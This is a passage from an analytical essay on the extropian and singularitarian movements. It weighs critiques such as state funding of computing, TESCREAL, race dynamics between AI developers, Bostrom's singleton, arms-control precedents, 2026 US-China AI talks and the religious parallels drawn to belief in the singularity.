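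Benford, a physicist as well as a novelist, raised the matter of the losers in the 1998 debate. He wrote that most of humanity would take no part in the singularity, and that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. In physics, a resistive term is the part of an equation that represents friction or drag. The growth equation dI/dt = kI² sends ability to infinity at a definite date. Suppose we subtract a drag that rises with the cube of ability:

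dI/dt = kI² − rI³

With Benford's drag included, growth stops when I reaches k/r. The drag consisted of glitches, power failures and other people. Those who took off would still have physical needs to protect from "outraged humanity", so they could not simply leave everyone else behind.

Benford overstated the mathematics, because a drag can be too weak to prevent a runaway. A drag that rises only in proportion to ability, as −rI, holds back a machine whose ability is below r/k, but a machine above that level still runs away. Resistance must therefore come early or grow faster than the machine's ability. Benford also expected most people to be barely aware of the breakaway group, which makes early resistance unlikely.

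### Was the state only an obstacle?

Early extropian writing was fiercely critical of government. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* quotes calls to avoid "tax-extortion" and to ignore unjust laws. It also reports that the extropians called the US Food and Drug Administration their "greatest enemy".

Still, a preference for markets is a political theory. In 1991 *Extropy* published an essay by Morrow on "Privately Produced Law", an idea of the economist David Friedman, and another by More called "Order Without Orderers". Morrow and More asked who should make rules and whether a society needs a government to do it. Critics could object to their answers, but could hardly say that they had left out politics.

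The critics' best reply came from the history of computing. Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that the British government gave £17,470, a small fortune in 1834, towards Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the US Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. The internet depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years. Hobbyists, often unpaid, invented the personal computer and many of the programs that made the internet useful.

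Paulina Borsook, who wrote for *Wired* in its early days, tells the same history from her own experience in *Cyber selfish* (1996). She grew up in Pasadena among the children of government-funded scientists, who were grateful for the money and felt that they owed society something. Twenty years later, she found that Silicon Valley depended on similar public spending but raged against the government. One rich host at Lake Tahoe complained all week about the building code that stopped him from changing the outline of his enormous chalet. She reminded him that the government had also built the motorway he came on, cleaned his children's drinking water and kept the lake beautiful.

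In *Cyberselfish*, a lecture from September 2000, Borsook (2001) added the case of the network equipment maker Cisco. A journalist friend had told her that people on the chief executive's monthly conference calls muttered about the threat from government. She said the federal government had been Cisco's main customer in the late 1980s.

This history shows that the state paid for much of what the libertarians used. A libertarian can still answer that private investors would have paid for it eventually. But the history weakens the extropians' forecasts, because the extropians projected the falling price of computing into the future as though free enterprise alone had produced it. If the trend also depended on defence budgets, anyone who extends it is assuming that governments will keep spending.

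Borsook is less precise about the people than about the money. She admitted that she was using "libertarian" in a "weasel-word, screwy way", for a mindset that could include Republicans, Democrats and people with no interest in politics. A description this broad is hard to refute, and readers can't learn much from it about any one person. One of her examples, T. J. Rodgers, the head of a chip company, was at least consistent, since he organized petitions asking business leaders to refuse government subsidies.

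More debated Borsook directly. On 11 August 1996, he told the extropians in *Posthumanity debate on HotWired* (More, 1996) that he was debating an "anti-transhumanist" in eight parts on the magazine's website, and asked them to join in on his side. According to Hughes, Borsook accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. More later dropped "Spontaneous Order" from the extropian principles, and wrote in his commentary on the new version that liberty must come with personal responsibility.

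The members' politics changed less than the principles did. In a poll of the extropians' email list in early 2002, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 per cent chose other visions, most of which also involved a minimal state. More's recommended reading on economics still leaned heavily towards writers who wanted little or no government.

In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), Hughes argued for a different politics. His strongest argument is about catastrophes. A libertarian can respond to most dangers by proposing that companies pay for the harm they do and that insurers set the price of risk, but Hughes asked what insurance policy would cover the accidental destruction of the biosphere.

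Suppose a company's research has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people. If a court values each life at only $1 million, the damages come to $1,000 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. A fair insurance premium would be $100 billion a year, and the insurer could never pay the claim. The threat of a lawsuit therefore can't make the company careful enough, and somebody has to inspect the laboratory beforehand. Hughes thought only governments could do this, and reported that such scenarios had led More to support preventive government policies.

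The libertarian's best answer is that governments have built most of the weapons that could kill a billion people. Hughes could accept this and still want inspectors, but he would need a way to control the governments too. He admitted that such disputes are hard to settle, because each side compares the other's real institutions with its own ideal ones.

He also argued that transhumanists who want enhancement should, in their own interest, offer people regulation they can trust, because a frightened public with a choice between unregulated technology and a ban might choose the ban. He proposed that national health insurance cover enhancements, and that a guaranteed income and a shorter working week cushion the loss of jobs to machines. His allies later dropped the name "democratic transhumanism" and called themselves "technoprogressive", as he told an interviewer for IEET, the institute behind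 the survey of transhumanists described earlier.

Brin's comment in the 1998 debate was about accountability, which citizens and competitors, as well as governments, can demand. He argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets depend on people being able to check up on each other, and therefore on open information. He was suspicious of the enthusiasm for encryption and anonymity that many extropians shared. He thought distrust of authority had served the West well, but that a society that distrusted even its best institutions might fall apart before it reached any singularity.

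This objection is harder for an extropian to answer than Borsook's, because it starts from things extropians believed. Max More wanted many groups to experiment so that everyone could copy what worked. If a laboratory hides a failed experiment, others will repeat it, even if it was dangerous. Trial and error needs some institution that makes failures public, but the extropians wrote much more about protecting secrets.

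### An inheritance from eugenics?

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the values behind much of the drive to build general AI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They think that the movement's prejudices survive among the people building these systems, that the systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

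They do not claim that ideas alone drive the companies. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which sets out Torres's view, says that Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive" and that the bundle is the other part of the explanation.

Where an idea comes from does not show whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were both eugenicists, but that does not make their statistical methods invalid. Likewise, whether a machine could improve itself does not depend on who first hoped that it would. But an idea's origins are a good reason to look for prejudices that may have come with it, and Moravec's answer to Dery shows that the search would be worthwhile.

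The transhumanists' own record is mixed. In 2000 Hughes revealed that a ring of linked transhumanist websites included a neo-Nazi site, which advocated a state programme to breed a superior species. The ring's owner refused to expel the site and closed the whole ring instead. In early 2002 the World Transhumanist Association voted that doctrines of racial supremacy were incompatible with transhumanism. The extropians' politics helped them here, since people who opposed all coercion could not consistently support a state breeding programme.

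Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on their history. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can work out how to test those for safety. An engineer who knows that a program will only read chest X-rays can test it on X-rays from many hospitals, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do anything. This is a real difficulty with general AI, although a society might still decide that the benefits justify the risk.

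### Did "inevitable" end the argument?

Hughes thought the singularity appealed to libertarians partly because, like the Second Coming, it would arrive without collective action, and individuals could best prepare by staying at the cutting edge themselves. In the 2002 poll, respondents on average expected the next event that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017. Only 21 per cent expected steady acceleration everywhere instead of such an event. The poll did not measure how sudden respondents thought the event would be, but the answers suggest that ordinary members were more inclined to expect a break than most of the commentators in Hanson's debate had been.

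By 1998, Sandberg had warned that the grandest version of the singularity made many people feel helpless, because they saw it as "all-powerful and inevitable". Broderick, who quoted this warning in the debate, asked for "hard thinking and public dialogue" while people could still influence events.

The extropians also acted as though progress could be stopped. In 2001 Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, a political group to defend genetic engineering, nanotechnology and AI against opponents such as Greenpeace and the computer scientist Bill Joy.

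The claim of inevitability lasted longer outside the movement. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it from Vinge through Kurzweil to the leaders of AI companies. Vinge argued that competition would defeat any attempt to stop development, and Kurzweil called the singularity humanity's "destiny". In 2021 Sam Altman of OpenAI described a future that was both great and "unstoppable". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who later ran Microsoft's AI division, distanced himself from the singularity but still believed in exponential growth that people can hardly control.

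Fisher and Severini also describe how the belief could pass into expert opinion. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of AI experts. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run, and people who think the question is silly are less likely to reply. A politician who defers to such a survey may treat it as a technical finding, though it is partly a view about where history is going.

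They conclude that if general AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors thought that it was. Belief could plausibly affect when the technology arrives, since investors who are sure of a technology will fund it sooner. It is less likely to affect whether the technology can work at all. In the 1950s, enthusiasts were sure that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter, but electricity never became that cheap.

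Even a technology that is certain to arrive leaves most political questions open. Barbrook and Cameron's example was Minitel, the online network that France Telecom launched in 1981. The state company gave free terminals to anyone willing to give up their paper telephone directory, and millions of people from all social backgrounds used them. Perhaps some kind of online network was bound to come once computers and telephones existed, but France and America made different choices, so they differed in who owned the network, who could afford it and who was accountable for it.

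### Companies and the state in 2026

By 2026 government had become central to AI, which few of the early extropians would have wanted. On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means any AI. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the term, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

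The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. So companies lead the work, as many extropians would have expected, and the government negotiates with them over how they do it. Barbrook and Cameron had written that the real question was what sort of mixed economy the new industry would be, and the Accord is closer to a mixed economy than to a free market or a state programme.

It meets only some of the critics' demands. Hughes asked for regulation strong enough to resist corporate interests, and companies can abandon a voluntary promise more easily than they can ignore a law. Outside auditors are a step towards Brin's mutual accountability, but he wanted open information, and an audit that the public never sees would not provide it. The December and January deadlines deal with safety and do not settle who will own the machines.

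In 2000 Goertzel took comfort in thinking that the extropians were very unlikely to gain the power to impose their ideas on anyone. He was right about the organization, which closed six years later. But if Fisher and Severini are right, some of the most powerful people in the industry now hold a once-fringe belief that AI will bring radical change whatever the public decides.

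## Did they underrate coordination failure?

In a coordination failure, each party follows its own incentives, none can bind the others, and the result is bad for everyone. The early believers recognized this problem, but most of them had no remedy they trusted. Vinge claimed that nobody could stop the singularity, however much governments feared it, which is a claim of coordination failure. Drexler, Hanson and Bostrom all described competition that could destroy things people value.

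The extropians' belief in spontaneous order made coordination failure seem less likely, because it assumes that people's free choices mostly produce good results overall. This is often true when the person who makes a choice also bears the consequences. A baker who orders too much flour, for example, loses his own money. But a fishing crew that takes too many young fish from a shared lake keeps its whole catch and shares the loss with every other crew, so all the crews overfish.

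### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, are trying to build the first superintelligence, and the prize is worth 100 to the winner. Each can work cautiously or hurry. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning, but if only one hurries, it wins. Hurrying may cause a disaster, in which case each company loses 100 and there is no prize. The chance of disaster is zero if both are cautious, 20 per cent if one hurries and 40 per cent if both do.

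Two cautious companies can each expect 50. If only A hurries, it has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 100, so it can expect 60, while B can expect −20. If both hurry, each has a 30 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 40 per cent chance of losing 100, so each can expect −10.

| | B is cautious | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | A 50, B 50 | A −20, B 60 |
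| **A hurries** | A 60, B −20 | A −10, B −10 |

A gains 10 by hurrying whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both hurry and expect −10, though each could have expected 50 if neither had hurried.

Caution becomes the better choice for both companies if hurrying brings an expected fine of more than 10. If inspectors catch half of all offenders, the fine itself must be above 20. If they catch only one in twenty, it must be above 200, which is twice the value of the prize and perhaps more than the company could pay.

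Verification can work even without a fine. Suppose B starts out cautious but will speed up if it catches A hurrying in time. If A hurries, it gets −10 if B catches it and 60 if not, so caution is better as long as B's chance of catching it is above one in seven. This works only if each company expects the other to start cautiously. If A believes B is already hurrying, it will hurry too.

Whether the companies race also depends on how much a disaster would hurt them. If each stood to lose 200 instead of 100, it would do better to be cautious whatever the other did, even with no inspectors. But a company that counts only its own losses may still rush when the harm to everyone else would be enormous.

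### Drexler's leading force

Drexler described a race of this kind between states in *Engines of Creation*. He expected that the first state to build assemblers or advanced AI, which he called the "leading force", would very quickly gain overwhelming military power. He didn't think a balance of power could last, because "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

Drexler considered several ways to stop the race and rejected them all. A scientist who refuses to take part leaves the work to others. A democracy that bans the research may hand the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide ban would be better, but he saw two obstacles. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes, so negotiators can define what a treaty forbids, whereas ordinary computing leads to AI in small, useful steps with no natural place to stop. Inspectors can also find a reactor more easily than a program, which might be on a hacker's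 computer in a basement.

Drexler took cooperation between the democracies and the Soviet bloc more seriously. To verify a ban, each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, which he thought would require a relationship as close as joint research. The two superpowers had already flown a joint space mission in the 1970s. But sharing the technology would not by itself make anyone safe. Drexler compared the two sides to gunmen with their weapons drawn. Their power is balanced, but whoever shoots first can win.

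His own plan was for the democracies to stay far enough ahead that they would have time to be careful. They would use that time to build "active shields", automatic defences that would work rather like an immune system. The institutions in charge would need checks and balances, as much openness as possible and perhaps a role for the Soviets.

This is sensible advice for one side, but if both sides follow it, they are racing again. Drexler saw part of the problem when he warned that a frightened opponent might attack while it still could. He hoped that stable, open institutions would reassure it. Such institutions are a weaker guarantee than inspection, which he had already argued would not work.

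### Copied minds and falling wages

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they could write an AI from scratch. Factories could then produce new workers as fast as they could produce hardware, and each copy would start with all the skills of the original. Hanson calculated that billions of these workers could live in a single high-rise if they had very small bodies.

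His example is a contract lawyer who allows a copy of herself whenever she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. Suppose lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and she would find life worthwhile on $15,000. She keeps agreeing to copies until competition pushes the wage down to $15,000. If another uploaded lawyer will accept $12,000, his copies then replace hers. Copies of a few people who were unusually willing to live on very little could soon fill most of the profession.

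Competition would also change what people valued. Uploads would multiply if they worked hard, cared little about comfort and did not mind having a recent copy deleted. Investors would seek them out because they were the most likely to repay their loans. Raising children would be a poor investment. Hanson expected Darwinian evolution to become a powerful force in human history again.

Hanson did not call for anyone to prevent this. He argued that total wealth would grow, so people who owned shares could become richer even as their wages fell. If politicians had to act, he thought they should tax uploads and compensate the losers. In July 2000, he told the extropians' list that some redistribution would leave every creature better off. Robert Bradbury objected that people do not expect to have to compete with their children.

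Hanson's argument shows that a good deal exists, but a worker with no savings gains nothing from it unless a government passes the tax. Hanson admitted in the 1994 article that political systems had often missed deals of this kind and might miss this one.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Four years later, Hanson applied the same logic to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He imagined colonists spreading from star to star, where whoever arrives first keeps what they find. Colonists who stop to enjoy a star fall behind, so after many generations the frontier consists only of people who use whatever resources they need to keep moving as fast as they can sustain.

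This is very wasteful. On average, only one of the ships launched by a colony at the leading edge survives to settle another star, so a colony that builds a thousand ships loses 999. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves charcoal behind.

Libertarians usually answer that a commons needs owners. When Hanson announced the paper on the extropians' list in March 1998, Wei Dai suggested that other colonists nearby could enforce property rights. Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch someone who had slipped ahead would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In his model, nobody can enforce the property rights that markets need.

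The paper was mainly an attempt to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, and its prediction depends on selection acting over many generations of colonists. Sandberg pointed out in *Space races* that settlers who travel very far at each step go through only a few generations, so they might behave differently. Hanson (2008) himself wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. The paper is still clear evidence that many of the extropians' best-known thinkers had read and discussed a detailed model of coordination failure, since its acknowledgements include Bostrom, Chislenko, Finney, Sandberg, Szabo and Dai.

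### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom treated such competition as a danger that people should try to prevent. In his 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, he rejected the assumption that evolution will keep producing more of what we value. Uploads might replace parts of their minds with standard software because it worked better, until nobody conscious was left. Or they might stay conscious but give up music, humour and play, because those who only worked would otherwise outcompete them.

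A small difference in growth rates is enough for one group to end up owning almost everything. Suppose two equally rich groups share the world. One spends part of its income on music and grows by 9 per cent a year, while the other reinvests the money and grows by 10 per cent. After a century, the music lovers own 29 per cent of the total, and after a thousand years about 0.01 per cent. They are still far richer than when they began, provided that everyone has room to keep growing and the other group respects their property. Bostrom's danger is much more serious if either condition fails.

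Bostrom's proposed remedy was a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own position and control the main features of its territory. He discussed the idea further in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a superintelligent machine. It could stop arms races and protect the cosmic commons, but Bostrom did not claim that it would necessarily be good.

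For many extropians, a single world power, or singleton, was the greater danger. Drexler had written that having anything like a modern government police the whole world would be "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". A singleton would also remove the extropians' usual protection against mistakes, which was to let many groups try different things. If one country out of ten adopts a terrible policy, its people can see that the others are doing better and perhaps move there, which would be impossible under a singleton.

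### Joy's proposal and the replies

In an April 2000 essay in *Wired*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for stopping. He discussed a passage about people's growing dependence on machines, which he had read before learning that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but took the argument seriously. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves and because small groups might be able to misuse the technologies. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them.

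More argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish the Future* (2000) that relinquishment would not work, because less scrupulous people would carry on, and that it would delay cures for disease and ageing. Hanson had made a similar argument about uploads in 1994. He wrote that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban would only delay uploading until some country developed it, and that the change would then be more sudden because computers would be more advanced.

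The race example supports this reply when only one side stops. A cautious company with a fast rival gets the worst result in the table. But Joy wanted everyone to stop under a verified agreement, and the fact that stopping alone fails is a reason to want one. The extropians could answer that any authority strong enough to enforce the agreement would be dangerous. That position is consistent, but it left them with little to offer if the race itself was the danger.

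John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who were not extropians, thought Joy's debate suffered from "tunnel vision". In a chapter of *The Invisible Future*, they complained that it left out broader social responses and that remedies such as scientists refusing dangerous work looked weak beside the threat.

### What agreements have achieved

Vinge's claim implies that bans on useful technology always fail, but the history of arms control does not support a claim that strong. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Sixty years later nine had them, and most other countries had accepted inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors checked the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

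The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme, as one would expect when cheating is unlikely to be detected.

Biologists have also restrained themselves. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until the following February, when scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California. A later consensus against creating gene-edited babies failed in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created some, and a court in China later sent him to prison for it.

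These cases are easier than AI. Germ weapons add little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons, missiles earn no profits for their owners, and a seven-month pause sacrifices little. Vinge was writing about a technology whose makers benefit from every advance. The closest successful parallel to AI is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which ended most production of profitable chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but manufacturers had substitutes to sell. These examples show that bans don't always fail, but not that a ban on superhuman AI would succeed.

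In one respect, the chances of control are better than Drexler expected. By 2026, training the most advanced AI required large data centres full of specialized chips and could not be done on a hacker's computer in a basement. Governments can count and restrict these chips more easily than software. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes new American limits on China's access to such chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The United States was using these limits to hold back a rival, but similar controls could help verify an agreement.

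### The talks of 2026

The leaders of the United States and China discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. By late September, the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, although President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

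The September summit in Washington produced more definite results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that there were no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the small steps worthwhile.

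On 19 November Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, again in Shenzhen. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They still disagreed about regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned it could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

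The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be hard to verify, because an inspector can count missiles but can't easily tell from outside whether an officer weighed an attack or just approved whatever the software proposed.

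None of these agreements limits how fast either country builds more powerful AI. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. His position is close to the first half of Drexler's plan. The incident channel could still help, because the race example shows that two rivals who would otherwise be cautious may hurry if each wrongly believes the other is already hurrying.

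The laboratories also compete within each country, and the American companies' promises under the White House Accord are voluntary. In November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Competition has not prevented all restraint. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot accepted the lower score without waiting for its rivals to do the same, though the model still scored far higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent.

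## Did they underrate human irrationality, including their own?

Critics have accused the early believers of expecting people and institutions to adopt, use and govern new technology sensibly, and of believing in the singularity because it met an emotional need, above all the wish not to die. The extropians did underestimate how hard it is to make large groups reason well, though they worked on the problem more than most movements do. The evidence that the belief met an emotional need is fairly strong, and much of it comes from the believers themselves, but it does little to show whether they were right.

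### The rational extropian

The ideal extropian was always improving, including at thinking. When Max More revised the Extropian Principles in 1998, he made "Rational Thinking" one of the seven. He had already recommended pancritical rationalism, a philosophy in which a rational person keeps every belief open to criticism, including the belief in criticism. This is a good rule, but the person who holds a belief still has to judge the objections to it. Someone who badly wants cryonics to work can listen to every critic and find none of them convincing.

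The extropians hoped to catch such mistakes by having many people try things and copy what worked. This works well for random errors but badly for errors that everyone shares. Suppose a hundred towns each estimate what a new hospital will cost. If some guess too high and others too low, the average will be close. But if they all forget the nurses' wages, the average will be too low by about that amount, and asking more towns won't correct it.

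The extropians did not think institutions were quick or wise. When More forecast a surge, he assumed that companies would need years to reorganize around new machines. But a slow organization can still be sensible, and they wrote much less about organizations that act out of panic, fashion or wounded pride, except when writing about governments.

### Betting and training

Hanson's remedy for bad judgement was betting markets on disputed questions. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency was preparing a market he had helped design for betting on political and military events in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it as a scheme for betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone could test how accurate its prices were. Prediction markets have since become a large business, but much of the trade is in sport and elections, and few governments use the prices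 to guide their decisions.

The other remedy was to train people to reason better. In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about the systematic errors psychologists had found in human judgement. Yudkowsky's posts became the core of LessWrong, a community website that opened in 2009. In 2012 people from the same circle founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught these skills in workshops.

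One of the errors they discussed applies to stories about the singularity. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely, although each added detail can only make it less likely. Suppose that a path to superintelligence has five steps, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones do. Every step sounds probable, but the chance that all five happen is about 33 per cent.

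In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency began funding in 2011, less than an hour's training in probability made people's forecasts roughly a tenth more accurate. But most of those questions had answers within a year or so, and the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, say that experts judge best when they get quick feedback, whereas someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may get none for twenty years. They add that people are often good at estimating how long other people's projects will take, but not their own.

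The rationality writing became influential among people who work on AI safety, but it never reached most of the voters, officials and managers who would have to use and govern the technology.

### Warnings from inside

The best evidence that the belief met an emotional need comes from participants in the 1998 debate, most of whom expected superhuman minds themselves. Max More wrote that the singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He thought the strength of its appeal was exactly why it needed critical examination. Peter McCluskey worried that the word "singularity" could lead people with apocalyptic tendencies to imagine a square wave, in which everything changes at once, instead of an S-shaped curve.

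Sandberg separated three things that people meant by "singularity": the point at which progress starts to slow down, the horizon beyond which nobody can predict much, and what he called the Transcension, in which people become something completely different and unknowable. He thought the Transcension was the most dangerous idea because it closed discussions. People would say that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a religious believer says "It is the Will of God". Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for even trying to analyze that world, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans instead.

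Broderick quoted Sandberg's warning and regretted that the expected dates fell so close to those "proposed by the superstitious". He asked whether the hope might be a "cargo-cult delusion", a mistaken reliance on a god in the machine. He decided it was not, because science is fallible, scientists argue with one another, and their work might deliver what religions had only promised.

Brin placed the singularity in a long tradition of hoping that knowledge or skill would lift people to a higher state. His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power in the 1950s and space colonies in the 1970s. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for existing society, which is "often unkind to bright philosophers, or nerds".

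Brin then said that he believed in a coming singularity himself, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He may have been half joking, though he did argue that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in sanity and wisdom could save everyone. This is a reason to want such growth, but Brin offered much less evidence that it would happen.

### The comparison with religion

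Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, works out the religious parallel in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation from the present world, hope for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. He finds all three in popular books about robots. In these books, the human body is slow, forgetful and mortal, and people will upload their minds into a coming virtual world of intelligent machines.

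Geraci's main examples are books by Moravec and Kurzweil, both of whom also expected machines to bring back the dead by simulating them. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto belief allows manufactured objects to be sacred. When robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies and workers brought flowers. Geraci concludes that people can tell stories about intelligent machines other than the Western one of escape from the body.

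The parallel fits uploading very well, but fits More's surge or Hanson's growth model much less well. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in a reference work on such movements, compares the optimistic view of AI to postmillennialism, in which people bring about the golden age gradually by their own work. Extropians who preached effort and practical optimism were closer to postmillennialism than to the Book of Revelation.

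In 2010 Geraci argued that the promises mattered "whether or not they are plausible", because they affected public discussion and research funding. In a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, he used the parallel as a reason for doubt, asking why anyone should believe the latest apocalyptic vision when none has yet come true. He conceded that measured progress in computing is better evidence than a vision in the night. But in 2018 he thought Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, and he doubted that software that suggests email replies would lead to godlike machines. AI can now do far more than suggest email replies, though nobody has uploaded a mind.

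The argument from failed prophecies also depends on which earlier predictions we compare the singularity to. Predictions of apocalypse have a very poor record, but predictions that a machine would one day do something only people could do, such as beat the world chess champion, have a much better one.

The resemblance to religion is also unsurprising. Religions promised an end to sickness and death long before doctors could, so anyone who hopes for the same from technology will sound religious. In 1806 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. His prediction read like a prophecy, and it had come true by 1980.

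### Hughes and Ceglowski

In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008), a transhumanist, defines millennialism as the expectation that a perfect world will follow the destruction of this one and that a redeemer will defeat evil. He finds millennialism in Europe, India and China, and in secular movements such as revolutionary socialism and fascism.

*James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists four dangers Hughes describes: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalistic passivity, and the messianic belief that only a select group can save everyone. Hughes regarded the Singularity Institute as messianic because a few programmers hoped to build a machine that would protect humanity.

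Hughes wanted people to know about these biases so that they could separate a sound estimate of technology's dangers from the emotions that come with it. He did not conclude that the dangers were imaginary. Opposite biases can lead to the same mistake. An engineer might leave the off switch out of a new machine because they are sure that it will save the world, or that it will destroy the world regardless.

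Futurists share these habits of mind with other people. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports a psychological study in which apocalyptic beliefs influenced whether people wanted to prevent or ignore threats such as climate change and AI. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the comparison in Geraci's work to people who now expect AI to end in disaster.

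The best-known popular version is a talk that the programmer Maciej Ceglowski gave in Zagreb in October 2016. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the published text, has the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Ceglowski first sets out six premises behind the fear of a runaway machine:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain runs on ordinary physics.
3. Minds far better than human ones are possible.
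4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would work at electronic speed.
6. Whatever its goals, an AI would want to improve itself.

He finds the early premises easy to accept but disputes some later reasoning. He also argues that the belief works like a religion whose followers build their god rather than start with one, and that people may reasonably distrust a clever argument because of the culture around it. This is a sensible rule for someone who can't check the argument. A person who knows nothing about finance should walk away from a stranger who promises to double her money, even if she can't find the flaw in his spreadsheet. But someone who can examine the six premises will learn more by doing so than by studying the people who believe them.

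### Did believers date it to save their own lives?

If fear of death produced belief in the singularity, believers should tend to expect it just before they would otherwise die. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT. She collected public predictions of uploading and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. But Kelly heard the story second-hand from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

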